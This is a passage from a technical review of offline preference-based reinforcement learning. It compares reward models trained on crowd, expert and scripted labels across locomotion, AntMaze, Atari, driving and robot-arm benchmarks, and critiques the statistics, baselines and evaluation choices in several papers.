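4. The penalty then dominates, and the policy copies the recorded action whether it was good or bad.

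This can't be the whole explanation, because on walker2d-medium TD3BC scored 26.3 and 46.0 in the two experiments, well below the 68.1 that copying achieves. Mistakes in the labels may also have given the MLP erratic rewards that TD3BC exploited. Neither group tested whether random noise alone would be enough.

Yuan and colleagues mention that CQL collapsed on hopper-medium-replay with crowd labels and an MLP, scoring 1.8. But it scored only 2.1 with scripted labels, compared with 95.1 for the oracle, and the repeat produced almost the same numbers. CQL evidently fails with these learned rewards whether the labels are crowd or scripted. In AntMaze, TD3BC scores close to zero on all the medium and large mazes even with the true reward, so its results can help compare labels only on the two smallest mazes.

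The claim that IQL is the most consistent algorithm is well supported. It has the best crowd-label average in five of the six combinations of domain and reward model. The exception is the transformer in locomotion, where TD3BC averages 71.8 and IQL 69.1, but in the repeat IQL scores 22 points higher than TD3BC.

However, IQL's consistency can be a drawback when studying labels, because some of it comes from IQL's ability to do well with poor rewards, as on walker2d-medium-expert. IQL is a sensible choice for training a good policy, but when testing whether two sets of labels differ, it makes sense to run a more sensitive algorithm as well. An experiment with only IQL would have missed the largest difference in this study.

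### Whether crowd labels favour the transformer

The transformer beats the MLP in eight of the nine averages with crowd labels but in only four of nine with scripted ones. This is the best evidence in the experiment that human labels can change which reward model performs better. The exception is IQL in locomotion, and it depends entirely on the dubious score of 22.65 for hopper-medium-replay. Without that score, the transformer leads by 74.9 to 71.6.

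The repeat supports the pattern in locomotion. With crowd labels, the transformer leads by 3 points with IQL, 5 with CQL and 8 with TD3BC. With scripted labels, it leads by 4 with CQL but trails by 11 with IQL and 9 with TD3BC.

These results don't yet show that people judge clips in the way the transformer is designed to model. Much of the TD3BC result comes from the MLP's collapse, and 7.5 of the 11 points with IQL come from the unstable scripted score on hopper-medium-expert. The two models also differed in more than architecture, since the MLP combined three networks and the transformer was a single one.

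Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer helps most when the benchmark reward is sparse, because it can pick out the key events that people notice. If so, it should have a clear advantage on AntMaze, where the reward is sparse. With CQL, the transformer's average is 13 points higher than the MLP's, but the results vary by maze. The MLP wins on large-play by 44.5 to 19.3, while on large-diverse it scores zero and the transformer scores 33.0. With IQL, the two averages are nearly equal, at 55.9 and 56.1.

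The IQL result is also relevant to the expert labels, because the transformer's biggest success with those labels was in AntMaze. The next table compares the two studies on the four mazes they share.

| Labels | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted, Kim and colleagues | 26.3 | 50.0 |
| Expert, Kim and colleagues | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Scripted, Yuan and colleagues | 57.5 | 52.7 |
| Crowd, Yuan and colleagues | 51.7 | 51.1 |

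With either kind of label, the transformer scores about 50, while the MLP scores about 31 points higher in the second study than in the first. An MLP can therefore handle AntMaze. It is unclear which change helped it, because Yuan and colleagues used at least twice as many queries for each maze, longer clips and three networks. The transformer may simply need fewer labels, which would still be a practical advantage when labelling is expensive.

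The mismatch between recorded and tested goals affects all these AntMaze scores. It may affect crowd and scripted labels differently, because people may have judged the ants by a goal that the script didn't use.

### Atari

For five Atari games, Yuan and colleagues trained an image-based reward model on 2,000 queries per game and used a version of CQL for discrete actions. The table gives raw game scores over three seeds.

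| Game | Oracle | Scripted | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Crowd labels do better than scripted labels in every game, but the leads in Boxing, Enduro and Pong are far smaller than the variation between seeds. The Q\*bert lead is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with only three seeds. Only Breakout shows a difference that training noise is unlikely to explain.

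Yuan and colleagues suspect that people notice details of the game that a simple reward function misses. This explanation seems weaker for Breakout, where their instructions told annotators to prefer the clip with the higher score, as the script does.

Ties could explain why the crowd still did better. A clip lasts 40 steps, or two seconds of video, and in many clips the ball may not hit a brick. If both clips score zero, the script cannot rank them. A person can see that one paddle is under the ball and the other is about to miss it, and may prefer the first clip despite the instructions. The crowd labels would then contain information about future points that the clip's score lacks. To check this, researchers could count the tied pairs and retrain both reward models without them. If the crowd's advantage disappeared, a script that included the score from a few seconds after each clip might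 do as well as the people.

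## Testing newer methods on the released human labels

Since 2024, several groups have tested new methods on the released human labels, and most report a large gain over a plain MLP reward model. On the locomotion tasks, much of that gain comes from using a baseline MLP that scores far below other groups' MLPs trained on the same labels. A better MLP scores close to most of the newer methods. Only Pang and colleagues tested their methods on both human and scripted labels for the same tasks, and they found average gains with both.

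### PrefMMT

The original transformer reward model reads a clip as one sequence of alternating states and actions. In *PrefMMT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that people pay attention to how actions fit the situation, such as whether a gripper's angle of approach suits the object's orientation. Their reward model therefore runs the states and actions through separate transformers. A further layer lets each sequence draw on the other, and the model averages the two results to score each step. The unweighted sum of these scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula.

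Zhao and colleagues trained each reward model on 100 human queries per task and ran IQL five times. They used the expert labels from Kim and colleagues for locomotion and AntMaze, and collected their own labels with the same procedure for four Meta-World tasks. The table gives normalised scores for locomotion and AntMaze and success rates for Meta-World.

| Domain | True reward | MLP | Original transformer | PrefMMT |
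|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (4 datasets) | 75.9 | 69.5 | 83.0 | 88.3 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 48.8 | 17.3 | 41.1 | 56.4 |
| Meta-World (4 tasks) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.3 | 73.1 |

PrefMMT gains 19, 39 and 10 points over the MLP. The locomotion gain looks much less impressive next to the carefully tuned MLP of Hejna and Sadigh, which averaged 87.8 on the same four datasets. The comparison isn't exact, because the two medium-replay datasets have 500 expert labels each and PrefMMT used only 100. PrefMMT may well need fewer labels, but its lead doesn't show that an MLP can't learn these preferences.

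The AntMaze gain is more convincing because Kim and colleagues also got only 20.2 from an MLP with expert labels. But Uni-RLHF's MLP averaged 51.7 on AntMaze with its larger set of crowd labels.

On Meta-World, the true reward, the MLP trained on 100 answers and the original transformer score within a point of each other. The reward may therefore hardly matter on these recordings, in which case PrefMMT's extra 10 points would need another explanation. Training with every reward set to zero would test this.

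The published standard deviations are also surprisingly small. On hopper-medium-expert, the true reward gives 69.2 with a standard deviation of 3.2 over five runs, whereas Kim and colleagues found a standard deviation of 41.5 over eight. The smaller figure probably leaves out much of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the benchmark reward. On the four tasks where another method scored higher than PrefMMT, they compared each model's predictions with human answers on 50 new pairs, and PrefMMT's predictions correlated better with the answers. This test is closer to what a reward model is for, and the same figures for every task would be useful.

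### RIME-offline and PrefMoE

PrefMMT fits a single set of preferences, which could be a problem if annotators make mistakes or apply different standards. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies on Uni-RLHF's crowd labels: filtering out doubtful labels and combining several reward models.

The filter comes from RIME, which Cheng and colleagues designed for online training. The offline version works on a fixed set of labels:

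1. Three MLPs jointly predict the answer to each query.
2. If they give the stored answer a probability below 0.1%, the filter reverses that label for the current pass over the data.
3. If the stored answer looks doubtful but not that improbable, the filter leaves the query out of the pass.
4. The filter judges every label again on the next pass, so no decision is permanent.

Long clips make the 0.1% limit easy to reach. Uni-RLHF's locomotion clips have 200 steps, and a probability of 0.1% corresponds to a gap of 6.9 between the two clips' total scores, or an average of only 0.035 per step on a scale from −1 to 1. A small but consistent error in the reward model could therefore reverse a correct label.

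PrefMoE keeps the separate state and action transformers of PrefMMT but replaces the layer that combines them with four "experts", each with its own parameters. A small network uses the whole clip to assign the experts weights that add up to 1. Suppose one expert has learned to reward speed and gives a clip a total of 3, while another has learned to reward steadiness and gives it −1. The clip then scores 1.8 if their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, but −0.2 if they are 0.2 and 0.8. An extra loss term keeps the model from sending every clip to the same expert.

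The weights depend on the clip, not on who labelled it. If one annotator prefers the faster robot in a pair and another prefers the steadier one, PrefMoE still makes a single prediction for that pair. It can apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour, but it can't represent disagreement between annotators about the same behaviour.

PrefMoE reports IQL results over five seeds on six locomotion datasets and two AntMaze datasets, and on five Meta-World tasks with the PrefMMT labels. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores. The paper prints 84.3 as PrefMoE's locomotion average, but the six scores average 83.5.

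| Domain | MLP | RIME-offline | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| AntMaze | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Meta-World | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

RIME-offline gains 7 points over the MLP on locomotion, 5 on AntMaze and none on Meta-World. PrefMoE gains 23 points on locomotion, 29 on AntMaze and 12 on Meta-World. The locomotion gains are several times their standard errors, which are about 2 points for RIME-offline.

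The text and the table disagree in places. According to the text, PrefMMT narrowly beats PrefMoE on antmaze-medium-play, but in the table PrefMoE leads 65.1 to 60.4. The text also explains why filtering hurts on most of the medium-expert datasets, but in the table RIME-offline is level with the MLP on two of them and 10 points ahead on the third.

### Better MLPs on the same crowd labels

The MLP is the weak point of the comparison. It scored 27.5 on hopper-medium-replay in the PrefMoE experiments, but with the same crowd labels and IQL, Uni-RLHF's MLP scored 87.1, and Pang and colleagues got 91.7 when they reran it. The next table gives averages for the six locomotion datasets that all three groups used.

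| Reward model | Who ran it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | PrefMoE team | 60.7 |
| RIME-offline | PrefMoE team | 67.3 |
| PrefMMT | PrefMoE team | 77.4 |
| MLP | Pang and colleagues | 80.1 |
| MLP | Uni-RLHF | 81.2 |
| PrefMoE | PrefMoE team | 83.5 |

PrefMoE's gain shrinks from 23 points to 2 or 3 when it is compared with the better MLPs, and RIME-offline and PrefMMT score lower than those MLPs. RIME-offline's result is particularly strange because it uses three MLPs with outputs between −1 and 1, as Uni-RLHF's MLP does. Adding the filter should not lower the score by 14 points unless it throws away a lot of good labels or the training differs in some other important way.

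PrefMoE's remaining lead comes from one dataset, halfcheetah-medium-replay, where it scores 56.3. IQL with the true reward scores 44.5 there in Uni-RLHF's experiments. Without that dataset, PrefMoE averages 88.9 and the two better MLPs average 88.7 and 89.8. A preference-trained policy could in principle beat one trained on the true reward by 12 points, but a result this unusual needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

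The comparisons within the PrefMoE paper are still informative because all the models shared one training procedure. With one expert, PrefMoE is the same as PrefMMT. The paper reports that a second expert added 4.2 points on locomotion and that going from two to four added another 2.7. It also reports results with extra labels reversed at random. For every additional 10% of reversed labels, PrefMMT lost about 6.8 points, PrefMoE 3.4 and RIME-offline 2.5. At 30%, RIME-offline had overtaken PrefMMT by 59.8 to 57.0, but PrefMoE was still well ahead of both. So RIME-offline's filter does protect against random mistakes, but the method started from such a low score that it never caught up with PrefMoE.

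Another experiment varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of queries constant. PrefMoE and PrefMMT did about equally well with 10 annotators, but PrefMMT got worse as the number grew. This would be the best evidence that people's standards differ and that several experts help, but it is hard to check because Uni-RLHF's documented format doesn't record who gave each answer, and the PrefMoE paper doesn't explain how it sorted the answers by annotator. The paper also attributes several results to high or low disagreement between annotators without measuring it.

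### DTR

Another option is to keep the MLP reward model and change how the policy uses its scores. An offline algorithm such as IQL can combine the start of one recording with the end of another, which is useful when the rewards are right. With learned rewards, it may also chain together pieces that the reward model happens to overrate. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (2024)* presents DTR, which ties the policy more closely to complete recordings:

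1. DTR trains several reward models on the labels, then combines and normalises their scores to relabel the dataset.
2. For every recorded state, it adds up the predicted reward from there to the end of the recording. This sum is the return-to-go.
3. It trains a policy that chooses actions from a short history of states, actions and returns-to-go. A high return-to-go asks for behaviour like that in the best recordings.
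4. It also trains value estimates like those in ordinary offline algorithms. Their influence on the policy starts at zero and can rise to a fixed maximum.

Pang and colleagues ran DTR on the crowd labels for all nine locomotion datasets. It averaged 81.5, compared with 72.4 for an MLP reward model with IQL. The 9-point gain is far larger than its standard error of about 0.6, but about four fifths of the gain comes from hopper-medium and hopper-medium-expert. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, where scores clearly depend on the reward, DTR scored 87.5 and IQL scored 91.5. Since DTR also learns its rewards with MLPs, the gain is better evidence about policy training than about how to model human judgement. Pang and colleagues didn't run DTR on scripted labels, so their results don't show whether its advantage depends on the kind of label.

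### DPR

Pang and colleagues' own method, DPR, gives up the Bradley-Terry formula. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover data from noisy copies by predicting the noise. Such a network predicts well on data like its training examples and badly on anything else. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, with added noise $\epsilon$ and predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$, DPR computes

$$D(s,a) = \exp\big(-\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(s,a) \rVert^2\big)$$

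which is near 1 if the prediction is good and near 0 if it is bad. Training raises $D$ for every step in a preferred clip and lowers it for every step in a rejected one. The reward is $-\log(1-D)$, averaged over different amounts of noise.

In effect, DPR learns how often a kind of step appears in the winning clip. If 70% of the clips containing a certain stride won their comparisons, $D$ should settle near 0.7 and the reward near 1.2. If only 20% of the clips containing a stumble won, the reward would be about 0.2. This avoids dividing a clip's total among its steps, but it doesn't account for the quality of the opposing clip, so a good clip that loses to an excellent one counts as a bad example.

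Pang and colleagues designed a second version, C-DPR, to deal with this. Its network makes two predictions for each step, one assuming the step is preferred and one assuming it is rejected, and $D$ depends on which prediction is better. But the training examples are the same, so the good clip that lost still counts as rejected. C-DPR changes how the network represents the preferred and rejected groups without using information about the clip each one was compared with.

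With IQL and crowd labels, DPR averaged 78.7 and C-DPR 79.3 on the nine locomotion datasets. Both scores are 6 to 7 points above the MLP that Pang and colleagues trained themselves, which is a fair baseline because it scores about as well as Uni-RLHF's MLP. On the six datasets used for PrefMoE, DPR averaged 84.3 and C-DPR 85.2, slightly above PrefMoE's 83.5.

### Which gains carry over from scripted to human labels

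The next table shows how much higher DPR and C-DPR score than the MLP on each kind of label. No other method in this section has published results for both kinds on the same tasks. The locomotion figures are averages over nine datasets, and the pen figures are averages over Adroit's pen-human and pen-cloned. The ± figures are standard errors calculated from the published spread over five seeds.

| Method | Tasks | Algorithm | Gain, scripted labels | Gain, crowd labels | Result |
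|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | locomotion | CQL | 23.3 ± 1.6 | 23.1 ± 1.9 | holds |
| DPR | locomotion | IQL | 5.8 ± 0.7 | 6.4 ± 0.8 | holds |
| DPR | locomotion | TD3BC | 5.6 ± 1.8 | 33.7 ± 3.3 | grows |
| DPR | pen | IQL | 16.5 ± 7.7 | 13.4 ± 6.2 | holds |
| C-DPR | locomotion | CQL | 23.9 ± 1.6 | 25.2 ± 1.7 | holds |
| C-DPR | locomotion | IQL | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 6.9 ± 0.8 | grows |
| C-DPR | locomotion | TD3BC | 0.9 ± 1.8 | 35.3 ± 3.3 | grows |
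| C-DPR | pen | IQL | 14.1 ± 7.3 | 21.9 ± 6.0 | holds |

Five of the eight gains differ between scripted and crowd labels by no more than about two standard errors, and the other three are larger on crowd labels. All eight gains on crowd labels are more than twice their standard errors, but on scripted labels C-DPR's gains with IQL and TD3BC are too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who tested C-DPR only on scripted labels with either of those algorithms would have concluded that it was hardly worth using.

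The hopper-medium-replay score for C-DPR with CQL under scripted labels is probably a copying mistake, because it is identical to the halfcheetah-medium-expert score (94.85 ± 0.93). The printed average implies a hopper score of about 83, which would lower the gain to 22.5 but not change the conclusion.

The two very large gains with TD3BC come from the MLP's collapse on crowd labels. DPR scores about the same with scripted labels (78.3) and crowd labels (79.5). The crowd labels evidently contain enough information to train a good policy with TD3BC, so the problem lies in the rewards the MLP learns from them. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, for example, TD3BC scores 70.7 with the MLP and 93.9 with DPR.

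Averages can hide large changes on single datasets. DPR's gain with IQL is about 6 points on both kinds of label, but it comes from different places:

| Dataset | DPR's gain, scripted | DPR's gain, crowd |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 2.1 | 20.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 35.2 | −4.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 1.2 | 26.7 |
| The other six, average | 2.2 | 2.4 |

So the prediction that DPR will beat an MLP on average carries over, but a prediction about any particular hopper dataset would have been badly wrong. As in the earlier comparisons, the standard errors don't include variation between sets of labels.

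### A possible survival bonus in DPR

DPR's rewards are always positive, whereas an MLP's can be negative. Some of DPR's advantage on hopper and walker2d may therefore come from positive rewards acting as a bonus for staying upright.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Pang and colleagues used the learned rewards to train new policies online with PPO, a standard algorithm, and measured the raw benchmark return. With DPR's rewards, the returns on walker2d were 1,030, 1,016 and 987, depending on which dataset supplied the labels, and the spread between seeds was under 30. The benchmark gives about 1 point for each step the robot stays up, so standing still for a full 1,000-step episode would score roughly the same. With the MLP's rewards, the returns were between −6 and 352. DPR clearly did better, but its policies may have learned little more than how to stand.

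HalfCheetah can't fall, so it gives a cleaner comparison. With IQL, DPR's average gain on the three HalfCheetah datasets is 1.4 points for both kinds of label. The gains with CQL and TD3BC on halfcheetah-medium-expert are much larger (35 and 23 points with crowd labels), so a survival bonus can't explain all of DPR's gains. A simple test would be to add a constant to the MLP's rewards so that they are all positive, then retrain the policies.

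Pang and colleagues also tried smaller sets of crowd labels with IQL. DPR averaged 64.8 with two labelled pairs, 76.9 with 50 and 78.7 with 2,000. C-DPR did slightly better with 50 pairs (81.3) than with 2,000 (79.3). Pang and colleagues suggest that unclear labels may mislead the model as the set grows. Another possible explanation is that most of these datasets need very little information from the labels. With two pairs, DPR scores 109 on walker2d-medium-expert, where IQL does nearly as well without a useful reward. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, however, DPR scores only 61 with two pairs, but 91 with 50.

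### SARA

SARA, the method of Rajaram and colleagues, also breaks up the labelled pairs, but it compares behaviour with the preferred clips as a group:

1. It puts all the preferred clips in one pool and all the rejected clips in another. If an annotator answered "equal", both clips go into both pools.
2. A transformer turns each clip into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it.
3. On each training pass, SARA splits both pools at random into two groups, and a second transformer turns each group into a single vector. Training pulls together the vectors of groups from the same pool and pushes apart those from different pools.
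4. After training, SARA computes one vector for the whole preferred pool. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity, from −1 to 1, between that vector and the vector for the recent behaviour.

One mislabelled clip should have little effect on this reward because its pool contains at least a hundred or so clips. But in a Bradley-Terry model, a wrong label for a pair of very different clips can push the reward strongly in the wrong direction.

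Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on expert labels for four locomotion and two Kitchen datasets, with IQL and eight seeds. They reversed up to 40% of the labels at random. One baseline was a transformer reward model with denoising, which drops the labels that fit the model worst, up to 30% of the total. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

| Labels reversed | Transformer | Transformer with denoising | DPPO | SARA |
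|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

SARA handles random labeling mistakes well. On the original human labels, however, it leads the transformer by only 1 point, scoring higher on three datasets and lower on the other three. Standard deviations on individual datasets reach 48 points, so this lead is very weak evidence that SARA is better.

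Rajaram and colleagues report a significant advantage over every baseline ($p < 0.01$), but their test pools all 24 combinations of dataset and error rate. Only six of those use unaltered human answers, and the test counts each of the six datasets four times as if the results were independent. The result supports the claim that SARA tolerates reversed labels, but doesn't show that SARA learns better than the baselines from the labels people actually gave.

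The experiment did not include a plain MLP. Hejna and Sadigh's tuned MLP averaged 87.8 on the same four locomotion datasets and expert labels, and SARA averaged 87.9. The two groups calculated their scores differently, but the comparison gives no sign of a gain over an MLP. There are also no results with scripted labels.

SARA's rewards track the benchmark reward more closely than the transformer's. The correlation is 0.73 for SARA and 0.34 for the transformer on walker2d-medium-replay, and 0.39 and 0.04 respectively on hopper-medium-replay. Rajaram and colleagues take this as a sign that SARA agrees better with the labellers, since the labelling rules resemble the benchmark reward. That inference is reasonable for speed and stability, but the correlation can't show whether SARA captures preferences that the benchmark reward leaves out.

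They also trained SARA on hopper labels and used it to compute rewards for walker2d. The hopper has one leg, so they copied its joint positions and movements to stand in for the walker's second leg. The resulting walker2d policy did almost as well as one trained on walker2d labels. They present this as a successful transfer of preferences. But a rough idea of good movement may be enough to score well on walker2d-medium-replay, in which case high scores there can't show that a method has learned much from its labels.

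### FB-PbRL

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the most recent of these methods, FB-PbRL, which does most of its learning before it uses any preferences. It first trains two networks on the recordings without rewards. The backward network turns a state into a vector $B(s)$. The forward network takes a state, an action and a task vector $z$, and estimates where the policy for that task will go next. Together they provide a policy for every $z$, so learning a new task mostly means finding the right vector.

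To find it, FB-PbRL averages $B(s)$ over each clip to get a clip vector $b$. It then looks for a $z$ that points towards the preferred clips and away from the rejected ones, according to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \cos(z, b_A)}{\exp \cos(z, b_A) + \exp \cos(z, b_B)}$$

Finally, it fine-tunes the networks together with $z$. Yang and colleagues describe this as learning without a reward model, but their derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features in $B(s)$. The method can therefore also be seen as a very simple reward model on top of features learned in advance. That could help when labels are scarce, because the labels only have to determine a few hundred numbers at first.

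On 16 DMControl tasks with 2,000 scripted labels each, FB-PbRL's average return was about twice LiRE's in the Cheetah domain and more than twice LiRE's in the other three domains. Yang and colleagues chose these tasks instead of D4RL locomotion to avoid the survival instinct.

The evaluation used human labels for only three datasets. The pen labels come from the release by Kim and colleagues, and the button-press labels from the LiRE experiment. The table gives normalised scores for pen and the success rate for button-press, over five seeds.

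| Dataset | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| pen-human | 76.3 ± 14.4 | 4.5 ± 1.8 | 70.2 ± 9.8 |
| pen-cloned | 75.1 ± 7.7 | 14.4 ± 8.2 | 89.0 ± 10.1 |
| button-press-topdown | 50.4 ± 9.6 | 70.0 ± 8.8 | 71.2 ± 9.5 |

FB-PbRL leads DPPO by 14 points on pen-cloned, about two and a half times the standard error, and by 21 points on button-press, more than three times the standard error. Its deficit on pen-human and its lead over LiRE on button-press are both within the noise. LiRE reached 90.7 on button-press in Choi and colleagues' experiment with human answers, well above both scores in the table. LiRE's poor pen scores aren't a fair test of it either, because the pen labels are independent pairs and LiRE needs ranked lists.

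The large advantage over LiRE on scripted labels therefore doesn't reappear with human answers for button-press, but the tasks are different, so the labels may not be the reason. The comparison also doesn't include a plain MLP, so we can't calculate FB-PbRL's gain over one.

The pen labels are a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the human labels for pen-human and 55% of those for pen-cloned contradict the benchmark reward. Random labels would contradict it about half the time, so the noise they describe would not by itself predict rates above 50%. With roughly 100 queries per dataset, the excess could be due to chance. People may also have judged something that the reward doesn't measure. Or the labels may have been reversed when they were loaded, since a 1 means "second clip" in Kim and colleagues' notation and "first clip" in Yang and colleagues'. In that case, the true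 rates would be 40% and 45%.

Whatever the cause, labels that agree with the benchmark reward less than half the time can't be the main reason for scores of 70 and 89 on that benchmark. FB-PbRL and DPPO both performed worse when Yang and colleagues reversed close to half of the scripted labels for a four-legged walking robot. On pen, the policy probably does well because it imitates the recordings. The basic version of FB-PbRL failed on these tasks, and Yang and colleagues got it to work by adding more encoders and a form of behaviour cloning. Running FB-PbRL and DPPO on pen with random labels would show how much each score depends on what people preferred.

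## Scoring policies when the benchmark reward is not the goal

Researchers ask people for labels partly because the benchmark reward misses things people care about, but they usually score the resulting policies with that same reward. A policy that does what the annotators wanted can therefore score lower than one that doesn't.

Suppose an expert walker earns 5 points a step and a random policy earns about 0. One trained policy lurches along at 4.5 points a step and another walks steadily at 3.5, and neither falls. Their normalised scores are 90 and 70, but annotators following the written rules for Walker2d should prefer the steady one. A score of 70 could also result from noisy labels, a reward model that learned them badly or a failure of the offline algorithm, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

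Kim and colleagues' justification, that their labellers were experts, is reasonable for AntMaze and Robomimic, where the score is close to a success rate and everyone wants the ant to reach the goal. It is less convincing for hopper and walker2d, because the labelling rules put stability ahead of distance, and it doesn't apply to crowd workers. Yuan and colleagues list the problem among their open challenges and note that their method is "still evaluated using predefined reward signals", which may not exist in a real application.

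### Blind comparison on AntMaze

One alternative is to have people compare the trained policies, as Kim and colleagues did for the four AntMaze datasets. They paired runs from agents trained with different reward models and chose the better run themselves, without knowing which agent was which. Across 40 trials, they preferred the agents trained with the transformer reward model to those trained with the MLP or the LSTM.

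This comparison adds little to the benchmark scores, although hiding the names was sensible. On medium-play, the transformer policy reaches the goal in about 70% of attempts and the MLP policy in 31%. If their runs are paired at random, only the transformer's ant arrives in 48% of pairs, and only the MLP's in 9%. A judge who looked only at whether the ant arrived would favour the transformer in 84% of the pairs where only one ant arrives, so the human verdict was almost bound to agree with the score. Blind judging would have been more informative on hopper or walker2d, where two policies can both stay upright but move very differently.

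The judges also skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. On large-diverse, where the success rates are about 20% and 6%, both agents fail in roughly three quarters of pairs. Skipping such pairs makes sense for finding the better agent, but readers should know how many were skipped, because a large lead among the remaining pairs could hide that neither policy works.

Forty trials is also a small sample. If there are no ties, one policy must win at least 27 of the 40 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

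### Driving: success, speed and comfort

For the driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues reported the car's success rate (in percent), average speed (in metres per second) and jerk instead of the total reward. Jerk is how abruptly the car's acceleration changes, and lower jerk means a more comfortable ride. All the policies use IQL with three random seeds.

| Scenario | Success, oracle | Success, scripted | Success, crowd | Speed, oracle | Speed, crowd | Jerk, oracle | Jerk, crowd |
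|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 53 | 52 | 70 | 9.75 | 10.04 | 7.10 | 6.98 |
| Cruise | 71 | 55 | 62 | 13.65 | 12.61 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Cut-in | 85 | 81 | 80 | 13.84 | 13.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Average | 70 | 63 | 71 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 3.30 | 3.23 |

The crowd labels do 17 points better than the benchmark reward on the left turn but 9 and 5 points worse on the other two scenarios, so the overall averages look equivalent.

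On the left turn, the policy trained on scripted labels does no better than the oracle, as you would expect if the reward itself were limiting performance. The reward subtracts 0.3 points for every tenth of a second, so a car that waits two seconds behind a stopped car loses 6 points. Near the end of the route, that is roughly the expected loss from a 10% risk of a collision, which carries a penalty of 40 points and forfeits the 20-point bonus for arriving. The crowd workers could not make this trade, because their instructions were to always prefer a car that didn't crash to one that did. Yuan and colleagues illustrate one left turn in which the oracle's car runs into the vehicle ahead, while the crowd-trained car stops and waits. A comparison based only on total reward could have missed this advantage.

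They also conclude that human feedback produced a more conservative driver that follows the rules better. The measurements give this little support, because the crowd-trained car is slower only on the cruise task and the differences in jerk are all smaller than the variation between seeds. Collision and lane-keeping rates would test the claim better.

The table also has no success rate for a policy that only copies the recordings. The weaker of the two agents that produced them succeeds 40% to 80% of the time, so the recordings' overall success rate is between 51% and 84%. Most of the rates in the table fall within that range, so it isn't clear how much any of the rewards contributed.

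### How human a walk looks

Some qualities, such as how human a walk looks, have no obvious formula. Yuan and colleagues turned the crowd's attribute labels for the simulated walker into a policy that a user can adjust:

1. A network learns from the comparisons to rate every clip from 0 to 1 on each quality.
2. For any set of target ratings, the clip whose ratings are closer to the targets counts as the better one. This produces new labels without asking anyone.
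3. A reward model learns from those labels, with the targets as an extra input.
4. The policy also receives the targets, so a user can ask for a faster or more human walk without retraining it.

To test speed and torso height, the researchers changed the targets every 200 steps and measured how the walker responded. To test human likeness, they generated three clips with targets of 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and asked five people who didn't know the targets to pick the most and least human-like. All five correctly picked the most human-like clip, and four correctly picked the least.

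Five people guessing would all pick the right top clip only 0.4% of the time. The evidence for the bottom clip is weaker, because once the top clip has been correctly removed, at least four of five people guessing between the remaining two would be right 19% of the time. A bigger limitation is that each target had only one clip. More raters would establish how those three clips look, but not whether the policy reliably walks that way. The instructions also told raters to mark down falling and shaking, so they may have been identifying the clumsiest clip rather than judging human likeness more generally.

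### Flips

The hopper learned double backflips from 300 answers, and the walker learned front flips from 200. These tasks avoid the mismatch because the benchmarks have no reward for flipping. Kim and colleagues collected the hopper's answers in three rounds of 100 and also published a video of a triple backflip.

Researchers can't use videos alone to rank two methods that both learn to flip, but they could easily add a numerical score. The simulator records the angle of the robot's body, so a short program could count the full turns in each jump and check whether the robot landed on its foot. Researchers could then report the share of jumps with two turns and a safe landing, over several seeds. This measure would work well as a test, though it might be a poor reward for training because an untrained hopper would almost never complete such a jump.

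### Freeform Preference Learning

More recent work on real robot arms has tried to find out which qualities people care about before scoring the policy. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot moving toast to a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. A single overall preference between these is hard to give and hard to interpret, so they collected a separate answer for each quality:

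1. An annotator watches two complete attempts and picks the better one on each of several named qualities, such as speed, hygiene or neatness. Training ignores ties.
2. A reward model built on a pretrained vision-language model receives the video and the name of a quality, and returns a score. It trains on the Bradley-Terry loss for each quality separately.
3. The reward model scores every recorded attempt on a chosen list of qualities.
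4. The policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions when given those scores as text. At test time, the user asks for high scores.
5. The robot tries the new policy, annotators compare the new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The table gives success rates in percent, based on about 20 attempts per method and task. The baselines with one overall preference train the policy in the same way.

| Training signal | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
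|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| One overall preference, more pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Named qualities | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

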